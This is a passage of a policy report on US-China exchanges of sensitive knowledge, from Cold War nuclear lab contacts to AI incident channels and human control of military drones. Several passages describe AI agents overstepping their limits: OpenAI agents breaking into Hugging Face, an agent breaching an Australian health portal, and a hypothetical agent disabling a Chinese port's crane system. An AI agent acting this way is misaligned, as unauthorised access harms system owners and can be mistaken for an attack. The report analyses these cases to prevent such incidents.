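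The United States learned a lot from these contacts. Agnew had brought home rock samples from Lop Nur, with his hosts' permission, and Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects how an explosion registers on distant seismometers. By 1994 Hecker's team had also concluded that Chinese warheads apparently had a weakness that China had good reason to hide from a rival. The warheads seemed to lack "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at one point.

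In October 1994 Hecker visited the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang, where scientists told him they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that week without telling him. According to Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the programme Hecker cites, the 1994 test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safer explosive. The scientists' explanation was therefore partly true, but the tests also made the weapons more capable.

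Hecker thinks China wanted to learn how the Americans ran their laboratories more than it wanted any particular secret. The Chinese weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself along American lines, with large experiments, computer simulation and its own graduate school. Hecker championed the exchanges and has a reason to play down what they gave away, which makes this admission more credible. But the Americans had published a great deal about their approach, and thousands of Chinese students saw American research firsthand, so the exchanges probably played only a small part in the rebuilding.

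### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document with details of the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. A House committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox, which had been investigating satellite launches, took up the matter in October 1998 and finished its classified report in January 1999. The committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. According to Johnston and colleagues, the committee also portrayed the laboratory exchanges as a pipeline for secrets.

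The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, which "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. The information helped Chinese designers avoid less promising approaches. An engineer's remark about a failed method could similarly save a rival laboratory months. The assessment found that the spying had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed forces. It also concluded that nobody could separate the contribution of espionage from that of scientific contacts, publications and China's own research.

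The claim about the exchanges had much less support. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the programme had helped China with its weapons, and wrote that none of its discussions came close to including information that would. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchanges, handled Chinese affairs at the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he was not a neutral judge. But Cox's committee had not identified a specific leak for him to rebut.

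Scientists may still have made careless remarks elsewhere. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts didn't know whether China had obtained secret documents or picked up classified information from American scientists at conferences and other gatherings. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that critics also accused the Clinton administration of playing down information unfavourable to the laboratories. Although the spying is established, it has not been established that secrets leaked through the supervised programme.

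A panel of outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the CIA's work. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel asked for a separate assessment of contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists, and warned against letting concern over secrets obscure the value of those contacts. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that Cox's committee had counted the harms of scientific exchange without weighing them against the benefits. He was right about the committee's report, though he had long supported such exchanges.

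The satellite cases are better evidence of leakage. When a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral failed in 1996, Chinese engineers traced the problem to the unit that measures the rocket's motion. A review committee chaired by a Loral employee suggested a different fault in the same unit that fitted the flight data better. The committee faxed its preliminary report to the Chinese before Loral had asked the US government for approval. The Chinese engineers then confirmed that fault and corrected it.

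The accident investigation was safety work, but it also made China's rockets more reliable. Cox's committee thought the correction could help China's mobile missiles. Johnston and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely, because missiles and satellite launchers work in different conditions. They thought the Chinese might gain more from watching Western engineers investigate a failure rigorously. Loral paid $14 million in 2002 to settle the government's case, and another satellite maker, Hughes, paid $32 million over its own dealings.

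According to Wortzel (1999), in *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*, an American general gave the PLA a computer simulation of battlefield command in 1988, over the objections of US diplomats in Beijing. Larry Wortzel, a former military attaché in China, wrote that a PLA college was still using it eleven years later to train future division commanders. He was arguing for tighter limits on such contacts, which Congress had just imposed by law. He offers only his own account, but if it is correct, this is the clearest case of an authorised exchange improving a rival's ability to fight.

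### How the channel closed

China was the first to cancel activities in the laboratory programme. In February 1999 its agencies told the Americans that work on verifying the nuclear test ban would have to wait for a better time, and then cancelled other activities. American agencies and Congress also discouraged contact.

Hecker tried to restart the programme in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the US government to state in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get officials to agree that it had been legal but not beneficial. The Chinese cared about the wording because many people in China had believed Cox's accusations, and the country's leading weapons scientists felt humiliated. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration agreed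 to the letter, and the programme never resumed.

Civilian work recovered for a time. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened in 2016. But official engagement on nuclear security has since stopped as well. In July 2026, the American nonprofit NTI helped host unofficial talks at the same centre to keep experts in contact (NTI, 2026).

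Russian sources suggest that China's weapons laboratory has worked with Russian institutes since the early 1990s on science more closely related to weapons than anything in the American programme. The United States therefore lost useful insight into China's weapons programme, while China still had a more experienced partner.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases suggest that safety knowledge is less risky to share when it is easy to separate from the weapon. A lock can work without revealing the warhead's design, and a cable can measure an explosion without recording how the bomb fired. Explaining why a rocket failed is riskier because a rival can use the explanation to fix the rocket. Similarly, an AI developer that tells a rival its model failed a test gives away much less than one that explains why.

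The gap between the two sides also matters. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so Hecker expected China to learn more from an exchange than Russia would. The United States and China are much closer in AI, so an American developer has less to teach a Chinese one than Los Alamos had to teach Mianyang, but a lead of a few months is also easier to lose.

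Recording the benefits during an exchange would also help. In 2004 Hecker's colleagues drew up a plan listing the benefits, risks and precautions for each proposed topic, but by then they were trying to revive a programme that many officials already believed had only helped China. A similar record kept from the start might have given Brooks evidence to show those officials.

AI is harder to share safely because a developer that receives working code can copy it and run it the same day, while a government that receives a sketch of a lock still has to design, build and test one for its own weapons. The command simulation in Wortzel's account is therefore a closer precedent for sharing AI software than the PAL is.

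In most of the nuclear cases, the government controlled the knowledge and could decide what to share. But private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI, so officials may not know what they could offer or what a company has already shared. The nearest comparison is Loral. Its satellite's insurer asked for an independent review of the failure, and the company had good commercial reasons to cooperate, regardless of the government's concerns about missiles.

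Unlike a lock for a nuclear weapon, which has one use, an AI safety method such as training on human preferences has many. RAND therefore recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. This should protect the most sensitive technical details. But if Hecker is right about what China wanted from Los Alamos, knowledge of how a good laboratory organises its work can also be very valuable, and banning technical topics would do little to protect it.

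## What may two militaries tell each other about preventing AI accidents?

American and Chinese officers may tell each other a good deal about how their uncrewed boats and aircraft should behave, but much less about how those craft work. The main American limit dates from October 1999, when Congress responded to the Chinese nuclear spying described in the Cox report by restricting what the armed forces may show the PLA.

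### Section 1201

Under section 1201 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), the Secretary of Defense may not authorise a military contact with the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 areas:

1. Force projection, which means sending forces to operate far from home
2. Nuclear operations
3. Advanced combat that combines several arms or services
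4. Advanced logistics
5. Chemical and biological defence, and anything else related to weapons of mass destruction
6. Surveillance and reconnaissance
7. Joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
8. Military operations in space
9. Any other advanced capability of the armed forces
10. Arms sales and transfers of military technology
11. Classified or restricted information
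12. Access to a Defense Department laboratory

Almost any conversation about military AI involves something on this list, since AI is an advanced capability that many officers expect to transform warfare. But such a conversation is unlawful only if the exposure is inappropriate and creates a risk. The section defines neither term, so in practice the Secretary decides whether a conversation meets both conditions.

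The only exception is for search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations or exercises. The two navies could therefore practise using drone boats to find survivors of a ferry accident, though export rules would still apply to any technology they shared.

The section binds the Secretary of Defense and covers contacts between the armed forces and the PLA. It doesn't bind the Treasury, which has led the AI dialogue in 2026, or AI companies, which have to follow the export rules instead. Bessent could discuss military AI with He Lifeng without asking the Pentagon. If he brought a US Navy engineer to brief PLA officers, the section would probably apply to the briefing.

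Congress originally required the Secretary to certify each year whether any contact had broken the rule and to report on the contacts, including the questions Chinese participants asked and what each side expected to gain. A 2009 law moved the report on contacts into the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. The version in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, amended again in 2011, keeps the ban, the 12 areas and the exception, but neither reporting duty. That is unfortunate for AI talks, because the defenders of the Los Alamos exchanges lacked a record of questions and expected benefits when they needed one.

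The PLA dislikes the FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act. In *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military*, Zhou Bo (2015), then an honorary fellow of the PLA Academy of Military Science, argued that the law had failed, since the PLA had grown much stronger anyway through China's arms industry, its own exercises and joint exercises with Russia. His argument is weak, because the PLA might have grown even stronger with American lessons.

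Zhou's complaint about how Washington uses the law is stronger. When American officers want to hear about Chinese nuclear, space or cyber forces, he wrote, they stress that the Secretary may approve the exchange. When the PLA asks about something the Americans would rather hide, they cite the law. Zhou called the Secretary's discretion a "waiver authority", although section 1201 has no waiver clause, only the undefined word "inappropriate". He added that Chinese officers can likewise tell the Americans that their questions are inappropriate under American law. Talks on AI accidents would not last long if the Pentagon asked what a Chinese drone does after losing its radio link and then cited section 1201 when the PLA asked the same question.

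The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a report defending the law two months after it passed. In it, Wortzel proposed that the United States do nothing to improve the PLA's ability to fight Taiwan or American allies, project force or repress Chinese people. He described the command simulation that an American general gave away. He also described seeing Chinese air force personnel at American air traffic control sites, where officers explained how to fit low-level bombing and refuelling around civilian flights. These procedures keep airliners safe, but they also help an air force train.

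Wortzel's standard would rule out advice that keeps a PLA drone from crashing, but not an agreement on how two drones should pass each other. Wortzel himself wanted a security dialogue with China, and Zhou cited the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane as a reason to keep talking.

### Definitions and doctrine

CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* lists agreeing on what words mean as the first step. It is also the easiest step. If an American officer calls a patrol boat "autonomous" because it steers itself, a Chinese officer who thinks the word means that the boat chooses its own targets may order his ship to fire first. The two countries also use "AI safety" differently, since the Chinese term covers threats to social stability as well as technical faults.

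The two militaries would also need to define any numbers they share. According to Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, the proposals in Imbrie and Kania's brief include a shared understanding of how each side weighs false alarms against missed threats. Suppose a boat's software recognises 99% of attack boats and wrongly flags 1% of fishing boats. In a strait with 5 attack boats and 5,000 fishing boats, it will flag about 5 attack boats and 50 fishing boats. A navy could truthfully call this software 99% accurate even though ten out of every eleven alarms are false.

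The two sides can agree on how to count such errors without revealing their own results. A rival would gain almost nothing from knowing the counting method, and section 1201 wouldn't stop anyone from discussing it. But a rival who knew the actual alarm setting could work out how closely an attack boat has to resemble a fishing boat to get through, so the Secretary would have good reason to call that exposure inappropriate.

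Statements of doctrine disclose what a military allows AI to do and who has to approve it. They could keep a commander from mistaking a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Suppose the US Navy has told the PLA that its patrol boats never open fire without an officer's approval. If one fires on a Chinese ship, the ship's captain knows that either an officer ordered it or something malfunctioned. He still can't tell which, but he has reason to ask whether the attack was ordered before he shoots back.

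A sincere statement of doctrine is weaker evidence of how a drone boat will behave than of how a crewed ship will, because the drone boat is controlled by software. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre note that a human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system follows its programming even when the result is not what its commander wanted.

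Statements can also be insincere. Lawfare lists regular exchanges of doctrine among the traditional ways to tell defensive behaviour from offensive, but warns that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about its owner's plans. For example, satellite pictures can show a missile silo but not a change to a drone's targeting rules.

A rival could learn from a military's doctrine which steps are slow. If every shot needs approval from an officer ashore, an attacker might try to win before the officer answers. The United States has already accepted some of this risk by publishing its policy on autonomous weapons, and section 1201 doesn't keep officers from explaining a public document. It would probably keep them from sharing unpublished rules of engagement, which are usually classified. In its May 2026 commentary, CNAS argues that an established policy helps American diplomats speak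 clearly without improvising. China publishes much less about its military's use of AI, so the Americans would gain more if both sides explained their rules in equal detail.

### Rules for meeting at sea and in the air

Rules for encounters at sea and in the air have the best record of preventing accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions rarer and less serious, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. The United States and China have their own understandings on safety at sea and in the air, and both navies accept a multinational code for unplanned encounters. The CNAS report recommends amending the agreements between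 the United States and China to cover uncrewed systems.

These rules need amending because they were written for crews. The international collision regulations, for example, require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". An uncrewed boat with cameras and microphones may satisfy that rule, but after a crash, two navies could easily disagree about whether it does.

Here the parties disclose only the behaviour they promise, such as a passing distance. A sensible rule would make that distance depend on speed. Two boats approaching head-on at 30 knots each close at about 31 metres per second, so they cover a 500-metre gap in 16 seconds. That is plenty of time for software but very little for an officer ashore who has to notice the problem, understand it and send a command.

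A rival could exploit a boat that predictably gives way. A Chinese captain could herd an American drone boat out of the area it was supposed to watch by repeatedly steering at it. Crewed ships can be herded too, but a human captain eventually notices the tactic. The agreement could ban deliberate herding, as the 1972 agreement banned simulated attacks.

Section 1201 is hardly an obstacle to such talks. The Pentagon signed its 2014 understanding with China on air and sea encounters while the law was in force, and the agreement did not require it to show the PLA how an American ship's radar worked.

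The 2024 CNAS report also proposes keeping armed drones out of certain zones and nuclear weapons off uncrewed systems. The United States would give up little by accepting the nuclear ban, since it has no such weapon. Zones are harder to agree on. China would presumably want one around Taiwan, where armed drones are central to its defence, and Washington would lose a military advantage by accepting it for the sake of safety.

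Rules work only while both sides want to avoid a fight. The report cites border agreements between India and China, which didn't prevent deadly clashes in 2020, although they may explain why the soldiers fought with clubs instead of guns. It also says that probably no agreement would have saved the American MQ-9 drone that a Russian fighter collided with over the Black Sea in March 2023, because the Russian pilot was interfering with it on purpose.

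### Marking uncrewed boats

A warship captain who radios an uncrewed boat and gets no answer may take the silence as hostile. A standard light, radio signal or painted mark would show the captain that nobody is on board. The CNAS report suggests it could also show whether a person is steering the boat remotely or the boat is steering itself.

The second kind of mark is much less useful. Autonomy is mostly software, as the report notes, so an autonomous boat can look identical to a remotely controlled one, and an update can turn one into the other overnight. To keep the mark accurate, a military would have to change it whenever the software changed, and the other military would find a false mark very hard to detect.

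The report also calls for a way for a system to show that its owner has lost control of it. Ships already have a similar signal. A vessel that can't manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other, and other ships keep clear. An uncrewed boat could switch on the same lights when its steering or radio link fails.

But a rival who sees a signal that a boat is empty and helpless also learns that he can take it without hurting anyone. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the American ship that had launched it. China returned it five days later and said it had acted to protect passing ships. An agreement on marking should therefore include a promise to leave disabled drones alone and call the owner. Jamming creates a similar problem, since an enemy who sees the red lights come on knows that his jammer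 works.

Officers could agree on the signal of two red lights without conflicting with section 1201, because the PLA can recognise it without knowing how a boat detects that it has lost its link. Explaining the detection method would involve advanced capabilities.

### Tests and past accidents

Each military could tell the other which trials a system must pass before deployment and who signs off on them. This could ease the fear that the other side is rushing. Horowitz and Scharre describe how militaries may cut testing short because they think their rivals are doing so, which makes unsafe deployments more likely on both sides. If the PLA credibly explained that it tests a drone boat for a year before using it, the US Navy would feel less pressure to finish its own tests in six months.

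Each military will find it hard to describe its precautions credibly, because both would like to sound careful. A detailed American account could also help the PLA get reliable boats to sea sooner. It is safest for the officers to say only that every system is tested in bad weather, in crowded water and under jamming, and that someone outside the programme reviews the results. They should leave out the scores and the conditions that caused failures. Section 1201 probably permits this general account, but sharing test data would be hard to justify, and the law specifically lists visits to Defense Department laboratories among the restricted contacts.

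Imbrie and Kania suggest starting with civilian work, such as joint research on standards for checking autonomous vehicles. Testing whether a car's software can detect a pedestrian in fog reveals little about any weapon. Imbrie and Kania would eventually have experts explore failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms, which monitor another program and intervene when it goes wrong. By then the parties would be exchanging working technology, and section 1201 and the export rules would become serious obstacles.

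Lessons from past accidents could prevent the most harm, but as the Loral case showed, they also reveal the most. Officers can avoid this problem by starting with accidents that are already public. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile. Britain published its findings, including that the soldiers' training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. American and Chinese officers could usefully discuss that case without disclosing any secrets.

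They could also discuss the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, since the press has already described it and China has an interest in it. The Pentagon could say what it changed afterwards, such as who now checks an AI-written report. It couldn't reveal how the analyst got the ship's manifest, because that would expose surveillance methods. Notices sent during or just after an accident raise different problems, because nobody knows the cause yet.

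### A human who decides, approves or can stop

According to Bessent, the pledge from Shenzhen is that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes. "Involved" covers at least three arrangements. They could apply, for example, to an armed patrol boat whose camera detects a fast boat approaching while the officer in charge is ashore.

| The human's role | What the officer does | If the officer is slow or the radio fails |
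|---|---|---|
| Decides | Studies the situation, chooses the target and orders the attack | No attack |
| Approves | Accepts or rejects a target that the software chose | No attack |
| Can stop | Watches, and cancels an attack that the software has started | The attack goes ahead |

If a human can only stop the system, a broken radio link leads to an attack because the human can no longer intervene. This arrangement offers the least protection in the situation both navies worry about, yet an official could truthfully describe it as human involvement.

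Requiring approval is safer in theory, but it can become a formality. If one officer supervises 20 boats and each sends a request every two minutes, a request arrives every six seconds. Nobody can check a target in that time, so the officer will learn to press "yes" without checking. The Patriot crew had to approve the shot at the Tornado, and they did. People were also involved at every stage of the chatbot error.

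Pressure to decide quickly makes this worse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make. The US armed forces face the same pressure. Horowitz and Scharre quote Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

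Neither country had ruled out weapons that attack without human approval and that a human can only stop. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but allows some weapons to choose and attack targets under an operator who can intervene. In 2022 China told negotiators at the United Nations that the autonomous weapons it finds unacceptable are, among other things, impossible to shut down once they start, a definition that excludes any weapon with a working off switch. Both militaries could therefore keep the Shenzhen pledge, on its loosest reading, without changing anything.

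Bessent also said, according to The Straits Times, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but nobody has said what makes an action major. Ramming an empty drone boat does little damage, but sinking a crewed warship could start a war, and the same software might do either. In its May commentary, CNAS raises the case of an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. If the target is a power grid, the country attacked won't consider it minor, even though no one fired a shot.

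Size is also a poor guide because a human can launch a large operation and leave the attacks to software. Suppose a commander orders 300 drones to sea and each picks its own target. That would satisfy Bessent's remark about major operations, which requires only that a human launch them, but software would make all 300 decisions to attack. If the pledge is meant to prevent accidents, it has to cover each attack as well as the launch.

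A better definition would be based on an attack's likely consequences. For instance, a human would have to decide on any attack that could kill people or damage a crewed ship, a crewed aircraft or a network that civilians depend on. The rule would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles. Ships' defences already do this automatically because people are too slow, and neither navy would give that up. The exception would have to be narrow, since the Patriot battery mistook its target for a missile.

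A clear definition tells the rival which actions a machine may take by itself. The rival could then stay just below the threshold for an automatic response or try to provoke one. This risk seems worth taking, because both sides are more likely to cross a threshold by accident if neither has defined it. Discussing the definition also requires no technical detail, so section 1201 shouldn't prevent it.

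Nuclear weapons are a more awkward case because nuclear operations are on the section 1201 list. CNAS wants experts to work out what the two governments' written 2024 pledge on nuclear launches means in practice, for instance whether AI may sort warning-satellite data before a human sees it. The Secretary could still approve talks on which tasks AI may perform, as long as American officers didn't explain how the US transmits launch orders.

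Liao also complains that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Unofficial talks can supply some. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that experts from the two countries have already simulated crises involving AI, and that these exercises were especially valuable. Working through the example of the 300 drones together would probably show where the term "major" is unclear faster than another exchange of statements would.

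### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Two multilateral efforts offer wording that the United States and China could borrow. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. It isn't legally binding, but governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments began endorsing in November 2023 left this out. In 2026, 54 countries besides the United States supported the declaration, but China has declined to sign it.

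The Netherlands and South Korea started the other effort, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries backed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China didn't. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

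The United States and China, whose drones are the most likely to meet, stopped supporting these texts as they became more specific. China would rather have the United Nations write the rules, partly to limit American influence over them. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Amending the two militaries' existing safety agreements would avoid both objections, and their officers already meet to discuss those agreements. If China refuses, the US Navy can still put the red lights on its own boats and publicly explain what they mean.

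## How would a channel for AI incidents work, and what should a message say?

Passing distances and signal lights are meant to prevent accidents. If an accident happens anyway, a government may have only a few hours to convince its rival that nobody ordered it. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could carry that message, but neither government has explained how the channel would work.

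### What is still missing

Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Boston 25 News, *Bessent*, 2026). The agreed texts are vaguer, and Stan points out that the White House text doesn't define an incident (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). As of 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

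China's Commerce Ministry counts the channel among the results of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. He Lifeng and Bessent may therefore end up in charge of it, although neither man's staff tests AI models.

The two militaries are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication. Beijing wants it, but shortly before the Shenzhen meeting the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department still disagreed about how much it should cover, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a report in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. No published text connects the military line to the AI channel. If an American drone boat rams a Chinese frigate, officials could reasonably use either the military line or the AI channel, or the office responsible for each could assume that the other was handling the incident.

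In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Beijing might well have suspected an attack if the platform had been Chinese. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, so this kind of accident has already crossed a border. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack.

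### The record of earlier lines

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the US Navy reported collisions to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy reported them to the American attaché in Moscow. Each navy could therefore deliver a document in its own capital, even if nobody on the other side was answering the telephone. The two navies also met every year to review recent incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

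The American agreement with China that comes closest to such a channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. It sets up regular meetings where officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it doesn't provide an emergency line. Experts cited by Kommersant consider it suitable for accidental collisions but not for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

American leaders have often failed to get through to Beijing by telephone. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that nobody answered American hotline calls after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the collision near Hainan in 2001. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel writes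 that the PLA didn't connect the call.

The 1999 call is the closest precedent for an AI notice because the United States was the one at fault. It had killed three Chinese journalists and wanted to explain that its planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military building. Beijing rejected the explanation, even after an American envoy presented it in person, so a working line may not be enough to get an honest message believed.

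After the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the MMCA meetings. UA.News reports that China also suspended the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh write that China made the link effectively unusable without formally suspending it.

One likely reason for the silence is that a Chinese official who answers has to say something before the leadership has settled on a position. An AI channel can partly avoid this problem, because a government reporting its own accident only needs the other side to read the message.

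### Competing designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published two designs in 2026. Elmgren and Koh proposed a small, voluntary, civilian-run channel for technical facts. Officials would exchange routine messages to keep it working, and would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about policy. They define an AI incident as a distinct event in which a system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

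The second IAPS design is more ambitious. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body, modelled on the MMCA, that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They conclude from the MMCA and similar talks that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both.

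The MMCA only partly supports that conclusion. Its meetings were narrow and regular, yet China cancelled them in 2022 and didn't resume them until April 2024. Restarting them was fairly easy, though, because the governments already had an agreement and a format. Officers also held a special MMCA meeting in Guam in September 2001, five months after the Hainan collision. The MMCA is therefore a good model for reviewing an accident afterward, but it offers little evidence that anyone would answer a message during one.

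In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), of the Tsinghua centre that holds the long-running dialogue with Brookings, suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points and build more formal arrangements later. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

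| Proposal | What would trigger a notice | Who would handle it | Military accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Possibly the State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator | Civilian agencies run the channel; clearly hostile acts by a state go elsewhere |
| Godek and Elmgren | Left to shared definitions | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | Existing defence channels, adapted for AI |
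| Xiao | Major safety incidents, unexpected model behaviour, serious cyber events, infrastructure failures | Named contacts in the relevant agencies | No separate arrangement |
| Triolo, in VOA | An agent's unauthorised access to computers | Technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators | No separate arrangement |

Xiao's contact points are the best place to start because the governments could name them in a week. The triggers for sending a message need more work. Elmgren and Koh's definition would leave out a drone boat bumping a frigate because that doesn't require a large-scale response, even though it could start a fight. Triolo's trigger might produce a notice every time an agent strayed onto a foreign website.

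A better test for using the channel is whether the other government could reasonably suspect an attack based only on what it can see. That would cover a small break-in at a naval shipyard but not a huge failure with an obviously domestic cause. Dangers to both countries, such as criminals stealing a model's weights, would need a separate trigger.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. But China also suspended climate talks in 2022, as Kimmel notes, so civilian status offers only modest protection. The hosts Elmgren and Koh suggested included the State Department, but the Treasury now leads the dialogue.

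### One accident, step by step

Suppose an American company runs an AI agent that looks for faults in its customers' software. At 2 pm in Washington, which is 3 am in China, the agent strays onto the network of Xiamen's container port and disables the system that schedules the cranes. Xiamen faces Taiwan, so the PLA might take the failure for the start of a war.

A company will probably learn that its agent is responsible for an incident before the US government does, but it may not tell anyone. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, which is far too slow for this channel. The law also targets developers of large models, so a small company running an agent on someone else's model may not have to report anything. Triolo thinks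 both countries need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents to their governments. Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting systems are weak, but they would set up the channel without waiting for better ones.

An official has to decide whether an accident meets the threshold for sending a message, and in the United States it isn't clear which official that is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or groups of bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on reducing risks. If nobody has clear authority, the safest choice for each official is to wait for someone else. A duty officer should therefore be able to send a basic notice at any hour without anyone else's approval.

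**Clearing the text** could easily be the slowest step. Diplomats will want tactful wording, intelligence officers will want to hide how they got their information, and the company's lawyers will want to admit nothing. The governments can avoid most of this argument by agreeing in advance on a form with blanks for the time, the place and the systems affected.

**Transmission.** According to Elmgren and Koh, the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for an accident that may be over by then. Text is also safer than speech. Washington and Moscow chose text for their hotline in 1963, with each side writing in its own language, so that nobody had to translate a tense conversation on the spot.

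**Authentication.** A hacker could try to prevent a response to an attack by sending Beijing a fake message that it was an accident. To guard against this, governments can use digital signatures. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key, preferably in person. The sender's computer uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text. The recipient's computer checks it with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a word. Each message also includes a serial number and the time it was sent, so the recipient can detect an old message that has been sent again. A valid signature proves who sent the message but doesn't prove that its contents are true.

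The receiving computer should confirm receipt automatically, so that no Chinese official has to decide whether to answer. The bigger risk is that the notice reaches a civilian office in Beijing and stays there while PLA officers plan a response. Each side needs a tested way to pass notices to its own military within minutes.

The sender should promise a follow-up message by a fixed time, even if there is nothing new to report. A review meeting can come weeks later, as it did after the Hainan collision.

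Suppose the company takes two hours to notice the problem and another hour to call officials, who spend an hour deciding whether to send a notice and three hours preparing the text. Sending and checking it take another 15 minutes, so Beijing gets the notice after seven and a quarter hours. If Chinese engineers trace the traffic to the United States within five hours, the PLA has more than two hours to consider what looks like an American attack before any explanation arrives.

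A duty officer and an agreed form might cut the time for the call, the decision and the text to half an hour each. The notice would then arrive after three and three-quarter hours, before the engineers finish tracing the traffic. Judging by these invented times, preparing the notice faster would probably help much more than sending it over a faster line.

### Three versions of the notice

The shortest useful notice might read:

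> Since about 3 am Beijing time, an AI system run by a private American company has disrupted computers at the port of Xiamen. This was not deliberate. The company is stopping the system. We will send an update within two hours.

A practical notice would add what the port's engineers need:

> The traffic comes from the network addresses listed below and should end by 7.30 am. You can safely block those addresses. The system changed crane schedules from 3.10 am, so we suggest restoring a copy from before then. We have no sign that the system reached other networks. An engineer is available at the number below.

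A full technical account would go much further:

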